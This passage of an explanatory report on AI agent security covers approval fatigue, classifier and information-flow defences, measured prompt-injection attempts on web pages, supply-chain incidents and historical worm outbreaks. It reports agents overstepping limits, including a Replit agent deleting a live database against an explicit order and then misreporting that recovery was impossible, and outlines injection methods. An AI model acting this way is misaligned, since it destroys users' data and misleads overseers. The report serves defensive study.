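Many of these designs fall back on asking a person for approval, which can work well when the danger is visible. If the assistant shows the manager a message to an unknown address with the price list attached, she will probably stop it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a vigilant user to prevent many attacks this way, but not those that hide data in a reply using invisible characters.

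Users become less vigilant as permission prompts pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone is little evidence of carelessness. In a more worrying controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

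Anthropic used the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary developers. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The change followed the reviewers' experience rather than the date of the review, though better code from newer agents could explain some of it. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell.

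Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script may contain any code.

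Asking users for permission less often, and about larger decisions, may help. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect dislike of the plan rather than fear of harm, but they show that people are reading. Designers can also make a careless click less dangerous. In a study of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. The researchers built a version in which that button granted a narrow permission, such as access within one folder. If the sales manager clicked such a button while answering Hartmann, the assistant could keep writing to Hartmann but not to the attacker. However, permissions set in advance may not suit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*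 (2026) notes.

Anthropic instead has a model approve most actions. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this mode, a classifier checks proposed actions that could do damage. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the emails or web pages the agent has read, so an attacker's text can't reach it directly.

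The classifier let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, far fewer than the testers did. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what its user wanted. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because the same kind of attack succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time without it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

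### Which products use these designs?

By late 2026, several large companies had put parts of these designs into products. Microsoft went furthest towards enforcing fixed rules. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. The post describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger's report contains hidden instructions to open a file of passwords and publish it as a comment. Even if the model obeys and opens the file, FIDES marks everything that follows as private and blocks the public comment.

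FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Microsoft and GitHub also added experimental support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but it was off by default and covered only some tools.

Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version of the idea. Its agent has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which Google says was partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern. The critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action and no untrusted web content, as 9to5Google explains. If it repeatedly vetoes actions, control returns to the user. The critic is still a trained model, so it can misjudge an action that looks reasonable. Chrome also sets a firmer limit by restricting the agent to sites relevant to the task, according to Google Cloud.

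The work involved helps explain why the strict designs remain optional. To connect an existing tool to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to specify the format of the tool's results, write code that passes on the tags and choose or write a policy. A tool that someone forgets to tag counts as trusted and public, so the easiest mistake is unsafe. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a second model summarise it, which adds a model call and means the agent has to work from summaries.

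Another drawback of stricter safeguards is that they slow work down. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes than those who don't. This may be because the keenest users adopted it first. Even so, a company can see that gain every week, but it may never notice an attack that a slower design prevented.

### What remains unsolved

Enforcing a rule is easier than working out which rule the user wants. An interpreter can't enforce a rule such as "don't share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive". A model could translate each request into exact rules, but if the translation were wrong, the interpreter would enforce the wrong rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can yet guarantee the translation is right.

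Tags also accumulate as an agent reads. When a model reads ten emails and writes one sentence, nobody can reliably tell which emails influenced it, so the sentence has to carry the tags of all ten. After enough reading, everything the agent produces counts as both secret and untrusted, and the policy blocks almost every useful action. Researchers are trying to measure each source's influence, for instance by removing one email and checking whether the agent's action changes. Until that works, somebody has to approve exceptions to the policy. A digital signature can prove that Hartmann wrote an email, but not that following it is safe.

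Some critics expect capable agents to find holes in whatever contains them, as the agents with the package service did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that those agents got out because the checks didn't cover every route. It also argues that fixed rules have an advantage over training. If a company removes a permission and changes nothing else, everything the rules blocked before stays blocked, whereas a retrained model may resist one attack better and another worse. The rules keep this advantage only while every route out of the system passes through the checks, and a company with hundreds of connected services may not have a complete list of those routes.

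## What harm have agents already been involved in?

Restricting an agent makes it less useful, so companies want to know how much harm the restrictions would prevent. Most of the attacks described so far, including EchoLeak, were proofs of concept with no known victims. Fewer real incidents are on record, and they consist of attempted attacks with no known success, a few attacks that hit real organisations, and accidents in which an agent did damage without an attacker.

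When judging whether an incident is evidence of a new danger, it helps to ask what the agent contributed and whether the harm would have happened without it. Thieves stole passwords and companies lost databases long before agents existed, so the involvement of an AI product isn't enough evidence by itself.

### Attempts: planted text on public web pages

Google's security teams ran the broadest search for real attempts, looking for injected instructions on the public web. They used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static pages such as blogs and forums. Software first picked out pages with well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". The teams then used Gemini to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fit the surrounding page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

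The later stages were necessary because most matches were harmless. They came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them.

Most of the genuine injections weren't attempts at theft either. Some were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in AI summaries of their pages, and some businesses told assistants to recommend them over competitors. Others wanted to keep agents away, and one site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading because it sends endless text.

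A small number of injections aimed to steal data, but they were crude, and the example Google shows is a site owner's experiment. Several sites contained commands for agents to delete every file on their users' computers. Google thinks these commands are unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-stealing injections that researchers published in 2025.

Detections in the malicious category rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, they would triple in a year. Google expects more numerous and more sophisticated attacks because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using agents to cut costs.

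But Google doesn't say how many malicious pages it found. A rise of 32 percent could mean 33 pages instead of 25, or 3,300 instead of 2,500. The archive also covers somewhat different pages each month, which could explain part of the rise. And if Google counted pages rather than authors, one person who put the same hidden text on every page of a large site could have caused much of the rise.

An injection does damage only if an agent with useful access reads the page and follows the planted instructions, so even a large, well-measured rise in planted text would not show a rise in harm. Google measured what people had written on their pages and could not tell from the archive whether any agent had acted on it.

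The search could also have missed the most dangerous attempts. It began with stock phrases, whereas many of the injections that beat the twelve defences in 2025 looked like routine office instructions. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including the sales manager's mailbox, where an attacker who wanted her company's price list would put the injection. Google's results are good evidence that criminals had not taken up injection on the open web on a large scale by early 2026, but they provide very little evidence about attacks aimed at one company.

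### Victims: a connector that copied outgoing mail

An attacker who controls one of an agent's tools may not need to deceive the model. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP connector that let agents send email through the commercial mail service Postmark. Its publisher had no connection to Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an address the publisher controlled.

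The agent only handed each message to the sending tool, as its user wanted. The connector added the hidden recipient afterwards, so a model that ignored every malicious email would have leaked just as much. A policy check on the tool call would also have missed the theft, because the attacker's address wasn't in the call.

A conventional program with a malicious mail component would have leaked its mail in the same way, but agents gave the attacker new targets. People were installing connectors by unknown authors to try out a new standard, and giving those connectors the power to send mail. Agents also send messages without anyone closely watching the outgoing mail.

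Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the connector, by assuming that a fifth of its roughly 1,500 weekly downloads led to real use. It then guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen messages a day. Only the download figure was measured. If most of the downloads came from automated scanners and curious developers, which is common for a new package, the real number of victims could be much smaller.

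### Victims: the poisoned LiteLLM release

A much larger attack followed on March 24, 2026, when attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Many developers build agents with LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from many companies through a single interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a machine for database passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, then sent them to a web address made to look like one of LiteLLM's own.

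In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid the code in the part of LiteLLM that runs as a server. In version 1.82.8, they also added a type of file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the theft could begin even when LiteLLM was not in use. FutureSearch was the first to report the release to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware could spread through Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines on which many companies run their services. When someone posted a public warning on GitHub, the owner's account closed it and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the account.

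The attackers probably got in through a security product. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. The two of them run LiteLLM, and they admit to three mistakes in how it prepared its releases:

- It didn't fix which version of Trivy it used, so it could receive a tampered one automatically.
- It ran every step of the process in one shared environment, including the scan.
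- It kept long-lived publishing keys in that environment, where the tampered scanner could read them.

With those keys, the attackers could upload to PyPI directly, without changing LiteLLM's public source code. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official server image were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components.

A widely repeated figure is 47,000 downloads of the poisoned versions in about three hours. LiteLLM gives no download count and says PyPI blocked the files after about 40 minutes. But it advises anyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours that day to check their systems, which may explain some of the longer estimates. LM Market Cap's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives an attack window of three to five hours and puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at about 95 million a month.

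That monthly figure works out at about 2,100 downloads a minute, so 47,000 downloads would normally take about 22 minutes. The poisoned versions would have taken longer to reach that number, because some developers ask for a fixed older version. The 47,000 downloads therefore fit a window of 40 minutes fairly well, but seem far too few for three hours.

The 47,000 downloads don't show how many victims there were, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly and a single company could account for hundreds of downloads. Some of those systems would have held no secrets worth stealing, but a single download could have exposed the keys to a company's entire cloud account. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the attack had affected it.

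Agents played a part in this attack because their developers had made LiteLLM popular, and because agent frameworks and MCP servers could install it without the developer asking for it by name. No model misread anything. Software that connects to many AI services is also likely to run where valuable keys are stored. Still, attackers had been poisoning ordinary packages for years, and the three mistakes would have been just as dangerous at a company that made accounting software.

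### Was an AI agent the attacker?

In some accounts, an agent played a bigger role in the LiteLLM case by starting it. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking open-source projects. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, calls it an autonomous bot. Over a week, it used five techniques against GitHub Actions, the service that automatically builds and tests projects. It ran its own commands in several of the projects and stole a token that allowed changes to one of the most popular projects on GitHub.

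Datadog, a monitoring company whose projects were among the targets, counted 16 proposed code changes, two bug reports and eight comments across nine projects between February 27 and March 2. It describes the attacker more cautiously, as someone who "claimed to be an AI agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. That caution seems right, because anyone can write such a claim on a profile page, and a person with a few scripts could have sent 16 proposals in four days.

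The supposed link to LiteLLM is through Trivy. Attackers broke into the Trivy project around February 28, during hackerbot-claw's campaign, and poisoned versions of Trivy appeared in March. If hackerbot-claw carried out the February break-in and the March attackers used what it had stolen, an AI agent helped start the chain of attacks that ended with LiteLLM.

LM Market Cap instead attributes the February break-in to TeamPCP, the criminal group it blames for the whole campaign. It is a weak source, a summary written on the day of the LiteLLM attack. Dholakia and Jaff, who are best placed to know about LiteLLM, trace the attack back to Trivy and do not mention hackerbot-claw. The accounts would agree if TeamPCP ran the bot or obtained keys the bot had stolen, but both explanations are guesses.

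In any case, the theft could have been done without an agent. LM Market Cap reports that the break-in at Trivy exploited a GitHub setting called `pull_request_target`. If a project's developers use this setting carelessly, GitHub will run a stranger's code with the project's permissions. This is another confused deputy problem, but it doesn't involve a language model, and a person can exploit it by hand. An agent could make it easy to search thousands of projects for this mistake, which is a good reason to worry about attackers using agents, but it isn't evidence that they are taking over the agents people use at work.

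### Victims: the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was probably the biggest theft of its kind. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. Binance published its initial findings on November 3, and Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes them at length. Binance refers to the three engineers involved as A, B and C.

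1. **June.** Engineer A, who worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets, went looking for a popular AI coding tool. He ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
2. **September.** A supposed project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine job site. After two rounds of interviews for a job that didn't exist, B downloaded a coding test to his work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.
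3. **October 20.** The attackers used B's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control over A and Engineer C, who wrote wallet software. On A's computer they found a token that let them deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.
4. **October 29.** They signed in to C's computer with credentials stolen from A, deployed a container and ran a script. This gave them access to the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

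The losses were so large because of what that signing service could do. According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), the thieves moved about 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. On the Ethereum network, they authorized their own program to act for a Binance wallet. Binance halted withdrawals, but this didn't revoke the program's authorization. Binance splits control of its keys among several parties, so no one could revoke it immediately with a single key. The revocation took until 00:10 UTC, about four hours after the first transfers.

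Binance says it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). That leaves about $3.5 billion missing. Binance has promised to cover its users' losses and replaced 98 percent of the affected assets within days.

Binance says that the AI tool was internal, that the attackers used it from B's computer, and that it helped them gain control over the other two engineers. It lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and Mynavi News reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. As HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* also notes, Binance has not said which tool this was or how the attackers used it, so it isn't clear whether the tool was an agent.

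Several different attacks would fit that description. The attackers may simply have signed in as B and given the tool instructions. If the tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, they didn't need to trick it, and the mistake was to give it so much access. They may instead have planted text where the tool would read it while working for A or C. That would be indirect prompt injection, and by far the most expensive case on record. Or the tool may have had a conventional flaw, such as a badly protected password, that would have been just as useful in a program without a language model.

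Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, describes the use of the AI tool as a new aspect of the attack. Security experts usually talk about attackers who bring their own AI, but here the victim supplied it. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, which summarises Segal's remarks to The Jerusalem Post, lists the parts he says needed no language model: the infected package manager, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions. Most of these are old methods. UNN's *Through a fake job interview*, citing Fortune, likewise reports that the attackers relied mainly on traditional phishing.

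The theft could well have happened without the tool. The attackers already controlled an employee's work computer and knew which colleagues looked after the wallets, so they could have sent A and C an infected file from B's account. They were also persistent. The Block reports that Binance blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of them with similar methods, and the FBI's suspects are the group behind the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But an infected file might have set off an alarm, as the tampered Homebrew did in June. The tool may have made the attack harder to detect, but nobody outside Binance knows what it did, so they can't tell how much difference it made.

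Binance also has a reputation to protect. Will Dormann, who analyses software vulnerabilities, objected when Binance described the malware as "zero-day", a term for flaws that defenders have had no chance to fix. In his view, two employees had run malicious software that the security products missed, and the term only made Binance seem less at fault. A vague reference to an AI tool could do the same. Binance calls its findings initial and has promised an independent review.

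### Damage with no attacker

An agent can do serious damage while working for an honest user on harmless data, sometimes because it has lost an instruction. A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness replaces older parts of the context with a summary. If the summary leaves out "don't delete anything until I approve it", the model carries on without that rule. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose email OpenClaw deleted, blamed this process. Her instruction had worked on a small test mailbox, but her real mailbox was much larger and triggered the summarising.

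An agent may also misread a request that is still in its context. "Clean up the old test files" could mean the files from last week's test or every file with "test" in its name. A colleague would probably know which was meant, or ask, but an agent may pick one reading and act on it within seconds.

At other times the instruction is clear and the agent breaks it. Developers train models to finish tasks, and when something gets in the way, the quickest solution may be to delete it and start again. Unless ordinary software enforces a ban on deletion, the ban is only more text in the model's context, and the user's request or the model's training to finish tasks can outweigh it.

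That seems to be what happened to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

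The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when a database search returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model produces such accounts in the same way as any other text and has no reliable record of why it chose a command. The agent caused the deletion by issuing the command against an explicit order, but Replit had also let it work directly on the live database, where a careless employee could have made the same mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

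Accidents seem to be more common than successful attacks, or at least easier to find. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* drew on 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and Anthropic had 52 real cases of overreach to test its approval system on. People notice when their files disappear and have little reason to hide it, but they may not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

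OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the larger developers, have also disclosed failures in which agents left their test environments and entered other systems.

Listing accidents together with attacks makes criminals look more active than they are. The accidents still show how much damage an attacker could do with the same access.

### What the incidents can and can't prove

Some attacks on agents must be missing from the record. The theft of the price list would look like ordinary mail from the sales manager, so an investigator might blame a stolen password or the manager herself. A company that did find the real cause might not have to tell anyone, since many disclosure laws cover only personal data or losses large enough to matter to investors.

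Segal points out that employees who fall for a fake interview may also delay reporting it, because they may have to admit to job hunting on a work computer. He wants companies to promise in advance not to punish people who come forward.

Much of the public information about these incidents comes from firms that sell protection. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells security for GitHub Actions, and Koi sold a service that checks packages and extensions. Their technical findings can still be sound, and other people can check them by inspecting a poisoned package. Their estimates of the number of victims, and labels such as "autonomous", deserve more doubt. Companies that were attacked often have the opposite interest, in making an incident look small or unavoidable.

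The lack of confirmed large losses from prompt injection still counts for something. The reasoning about repeated attempts applies here too. If each incident independently has a chance *d* of becoming publicly known, the chance that none of *n* incidents does is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If *d*, the chance of hearing about any one incident, is 1 percent, there is still a 5 percent chance of hearing about none after 300 incidents. If *d* is 50 percent, that chance falls to 3 percent after only five incidents.

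These values are only illustrations, but *d* must depend heavily on the size of the loss. Anyone can watch billions of dollars leave an exchange on a public blockchain, whereas a company may never learn that a competitor has its price list. So prompt injection is unlikely to have already caused a long series of disasters, but thousands of small thefts of information could have gone unnoticed.

The size of the Binance loss is well known, but few people know what the AI tool did. The connector and the LiteLLM release harmed people without deceiving a model. None of the three is a confirmed case of a large loss from injection alone, and such cases are rare at best. Stolen keys, poisoned packages and excessive access have demonstrably hurt companies that use AI, so they are better evidence for urgent action than the damage from injection so far.

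The record also mostly covers a period when agents had limited powers. In the PYMNTS study of November 2026, only a fifth of large US companies would let an agent complete a task, so attackers had fewer chances to do serious harm than they will if companies give agents more freedom. The independent review of Binance's tool could also change this assessment. If it shows that planted text steered the tool, prompt injection will have played a part in the largest cryptocurrency theft in history.

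## How did earlier changes in computing lead to security crises, and what ended them?

Few confirmed losses from prompt injection are on record, but that is not very reassuring, because the damage from new kinds of computing has often come late. Networked computers, Windows machines on the internet and websites built on databases all spread for years with weaknesses that specialists already understood. Once the damage came, repairs took from two days to more than a decade.

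### Networked computers and the Morris worm

In the 1980s the internet grew from an experiment into something that American researchers relied on. It linked about 50 networks in late 1983 and more than 500, with over 60,000 computers, by the end of 1988. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that each university or agency secured its own machines and nobody was responsible for the internet as a whole. Many of the people who ran the machines were researchers doing it part-time, and some knew little about security.

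About three-quarters of the connected computers ran some version of the Unix operating system, so a flaw in a common Unix program could affect much of the network. A mail program called sendmail had a test mode that accepted commands from remote strangers in place of an email address. Spafford notes in *The Internet Worm Incident* that many vendors and administrators left this mode on because sendmail was hard to set up without it. Another program, fingerd, which gave out users' names and phone numbers, didn't check the length of its input and so was open to a buffer overflow. Users also chose dictionary words as passwords and, to avoid typing them, let trusted machines log in without one.

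On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Morris released a program that exploited all four weaknesses. By the next morning it had infected thousands of computers, including machines at NASA, MIT and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. It kept reinfecting the same machines until some could do no other work. Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, was nineteen years old, but the rapid growth had begun only about five years earlier.

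The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is doubtful. According to GAO, it reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number at 1,000 to 3,000, and the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. Dacey (2003), in *Information Security*, testimony from the same audit office, still said the worm stopped 10 percent of the systems on the internet. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase them.

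Programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures within twelve hours and patches for both programs by the following night. Most sites were clean two days after the attack. University experts did nearly all of this work. They relied on phone, fax and whatever email still worked, because many sites had disconnected from the network, which cut them off from the instructions for removing the worm.

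In mid-November DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (later the CERT Coordination Center) to give people somewhere to report such attacks and get reliable advice. It had five staff at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 outside specialists on call. It could recommend repairs but had no authority to order them.

More than a month after the worm, several vendors still hadn't supplied patches for the two programs. One large vendor told GAO that a single repair meant about twelve different patches, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. In November and December, intruders used a third flaw to break into computers at Livermore and the research company Mitre. Berkeley had sent out a patch for that flaw in October. Mitre had installed it on many computers but not on the one the intruders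 entered, and Livermore was still waiting for a patch from one of its vendors.

CERT improved coordination, but it couldn't stop programmers from making the same mistakes. Spafford warned that they would keep using the standard routines that read input without checking its length, and that new flaws would appear as memories of the worm faded. The two fastest worms of the next wave, in 2001 and 2003, exploited flaws of this type.

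### Windows joins the internet

Personal computers brought a different weakness. Windows 95 let any program change any file, because it had to run programs written for Microsoft's systems of the early 1980s, which had allowed this. The Second Thoughts essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* points out that closing off this access would have broken thousands of programs. Antivirus companies could only block individual tricks. When they began looking for program files that had grown longer, the "Chernobyl" virus hid its code in unused gaps inside the files. The essay cites an estimate that the virus infected sixty million computers. Microsoft built a separate operating system, Windows NT, rather than repair the design, and spent years moving people to it, until Windows XP became common in the 2000s.

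The worms of 2001 attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software, which accepts messages from anybody on the internet, so better separation between the programs on one machine would not have kept them out. Microsoft also tended to turn on by default any feature that a customer might want. Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* that the best known of these worms mostly hit home users and small businesses. Many of them probably had no use for a web server and didn't know they were running one.

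The security company eEye published the flaw on June 18, 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The Code Red worm appeared on July 12. Its first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. On July 19 somebody released a version with random lists, which infected more than 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours. The worm had a built-in pause. When it became active again on August 1, five weeks after the patch and after heavy publicity, it still found about 275,000 vulnerable servers in a day.

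The White House changed its website's address to escape the attack, and the Defense Department briefly shut its public sites, according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Nimda, which followed in September, reportedly infected hundreds of thousands of computers.

The costs are much less certain than the number of infections. Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* attributes $2.62 billion to the Code Red worms and $635 million to Nimda. Divided among the 359,000 machines infected on July 19, the Code Red figure is about $7,300 each. That seems high for a worm that disappeared when the owner restarted the computer, although the total also covers Code Red II, a later and more harmful worm that left a hidden way in for other attackers. The losses were clearly far larger than in 1988, but the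 estimates can't support much more than that.

### A memo and ten weeks without new features

In December 2001, Microsoft engineer Michael Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, and left him a book he had co-written on secure programming. Gates emailed the next Monday to say he had read and loved it, according to Howard's account in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). On January 15, 2002, Gates told all employees in a memo, which Microsoft has published in full, that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. If they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security."

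Observers had good reasons to doubt Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, called it the company's third security initiative in a year, though he thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top. The Register mocked Gates for praising a simple change to the Outlook mail program that Microsoft had made only after years of public embarrassment. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging the company by what it did. Schneier on Security also doubted that a press announcement and a month of training could make the products secure.

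Microsoft then stopped work on new features. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported in February that the Windows division had suspended development of its next server system for a month, but the pause lasted ten weeks. In a later email to customers, reproduced in CRN's *Gates Memo*, Gates put the number of engineers at 8,500, so ten weeks of their time came to more than 1,600 years of work.

The engineers trained and then searched the existing code for flaws. They learned threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want from each part of Windows and how the attacker could reach it. This method turned up half the bugs they found. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that the work had cost more than $100 million by July, mostly because of the halt itself. Microsoft spent more than $200 million on Windows security in all of 2002. eWeek's *Microsoft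 Puts Meat Behind Security Push* reports that the company also delayed its new servers and a test version of its database product.

### Why Slammer still got through

Gates sent customers his account of the year's progress on Thursday, January 23, 2003. The Slammer worm appeared early on Saturday.

Slammer attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database product. In *Slammer Worm Dissection*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted at least 75,000 infected machines and found that more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes. The worm had no instructions to do damage, but its traffic caused flight cancellations, disabled cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre. Dacey adds that it blocked communication between computers at a nuclear power plant.

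The speed came from a small technical difference. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, and it could send the next one without waiting. If the number of infected machines doubles every T minutes, growing from one machine to N takes about

T × log₂N

The number of machines infected by Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes. Reaching 75,000 machines from one takes about 16 doublings, or about ten hours at that rate. Slammer spread roughly a hundred times faster, so it would need about six minutes. This estimate ignores the slowdown at the end, when few vulnerable machines are left or the network is full. Many network operators began blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, which was a good response by the standards of 1988, but by then nearly every vulnerable machine was infected.

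Microsoft's engineers had done their part by releasing a patch for this flaw in July 2002, six months before the attack, so the attack didn't necessarily mean that the memo had failed. Gates could tell 8,500 people to stop work, but he couldn't patch the databases that customers had already installed. Each owner had to hear about the patch, test it and apply it. Even a determined company could fail at this. According to media reports that Dacey cites, Slammer infected some of Microsoft's own systems.

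Customers often had less time than that. Moore and colleagues give the dates for Code Red, and Dacey those for the other worms.

| Worm | Patch available | Worm released | Gap | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 26, 2001 | July 12, 2001 | 16 days | More than 359,000 machines |
| Nimda | August 2001 | September 2001 | About a month | Hundreds of thousands |
| Slammer | July 2002 | January 25, 2003 | Six months | At least 75,000 |
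| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | 26 days | More than 120,000 in 36 hours |

A company with thousands of computers might reasonably need more than 16 days to test a patch, because a faulty patch can also stop the business, but six months is harder to excuse. CERT thought that keeping systems up to date would prevent about 95 percent of break-ins, but that depended on millions of people doing careful work on time.

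Microsoft gave Windows Server 2003 safer defaults by turning off several services that it would once have left running. This protected customers from flaws in those services even if they never read a security bulletin. The system was due in April 2003, fifteen months after the memo, so it was not yet on sale when Slammer spread.

Making the new way of working permanent took longer. Microsoft approved its Security Development Lifecycle about two years after the memo, according to the company's *A Decade of SDL*. The process required threat modelling, code reviews and a final check by a team that hadn't built the product. It was still becoming mandatory in March 2005, when *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) described the early results.

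The best of those results concerned IIS, the web server software that Code Red had attacked. In the two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the version of IIS it included, for a flaw in a component that customers had to install separately. Lipner and Howard were assessing a programme they ran themselves at Microsoft, and they wrote that it was too early for firm conclusions. A count of bulletins also omits unreported flaws. Still, many people look for flaws in a popular web server, so a single bulletin in two years is a good sign.

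The episode lasted about ten years from the release of Windows 95. The worst worms came six to eight years in, and moving from the memo to a mandatory process took about three years, partly overlapping with the attacks.

### Websites built on databases

In the late 1990s, shops, banks and forums began to replace fixed web pages with pages built from a database, using whatever the visitor had typed. A flaw called SQL injection spread with these sites. The hacker magazine Phrack described it in 1998. David C dates the first descriptions only to the 1990s and puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010.

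That is a delay of about twelve years, even though programmers could already write parameterised queries in the 1990s. The mistake persisted because joining pieces of text was easier, it worked in every test that didn't involve an attacker, and tutorials taught it. Every new website was another chance to make it. David C writes that by 2010 databases were a core part of many sites, few of which had dealt with the risk.

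The response had no equivalent of the Gates memo, since no single company wrote the world's websites. OWASP, the non-profit that now ranks the dangers of agents, began in 2001 and spent years warning web developers about injection. In 2004 the large card companies issued a joint security standard requiring merchants to guard against it. Both came well before the peak, so warnings and rules clearly weren't enough.

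David C credits the eventual decline of SQL injection to better defaults and methods, which came after a decade of break-ins and leaked data. Programmers increasingly used frameworks, ready-made code for building websites, that wrote the database queries for them and kept the input separate. They no longer had to remember the danger, because the default code avoided it. David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites, though he gives no figures. The decline must have been gradual, since old sites can stay online for years after the tools improve.

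### When the effort came first

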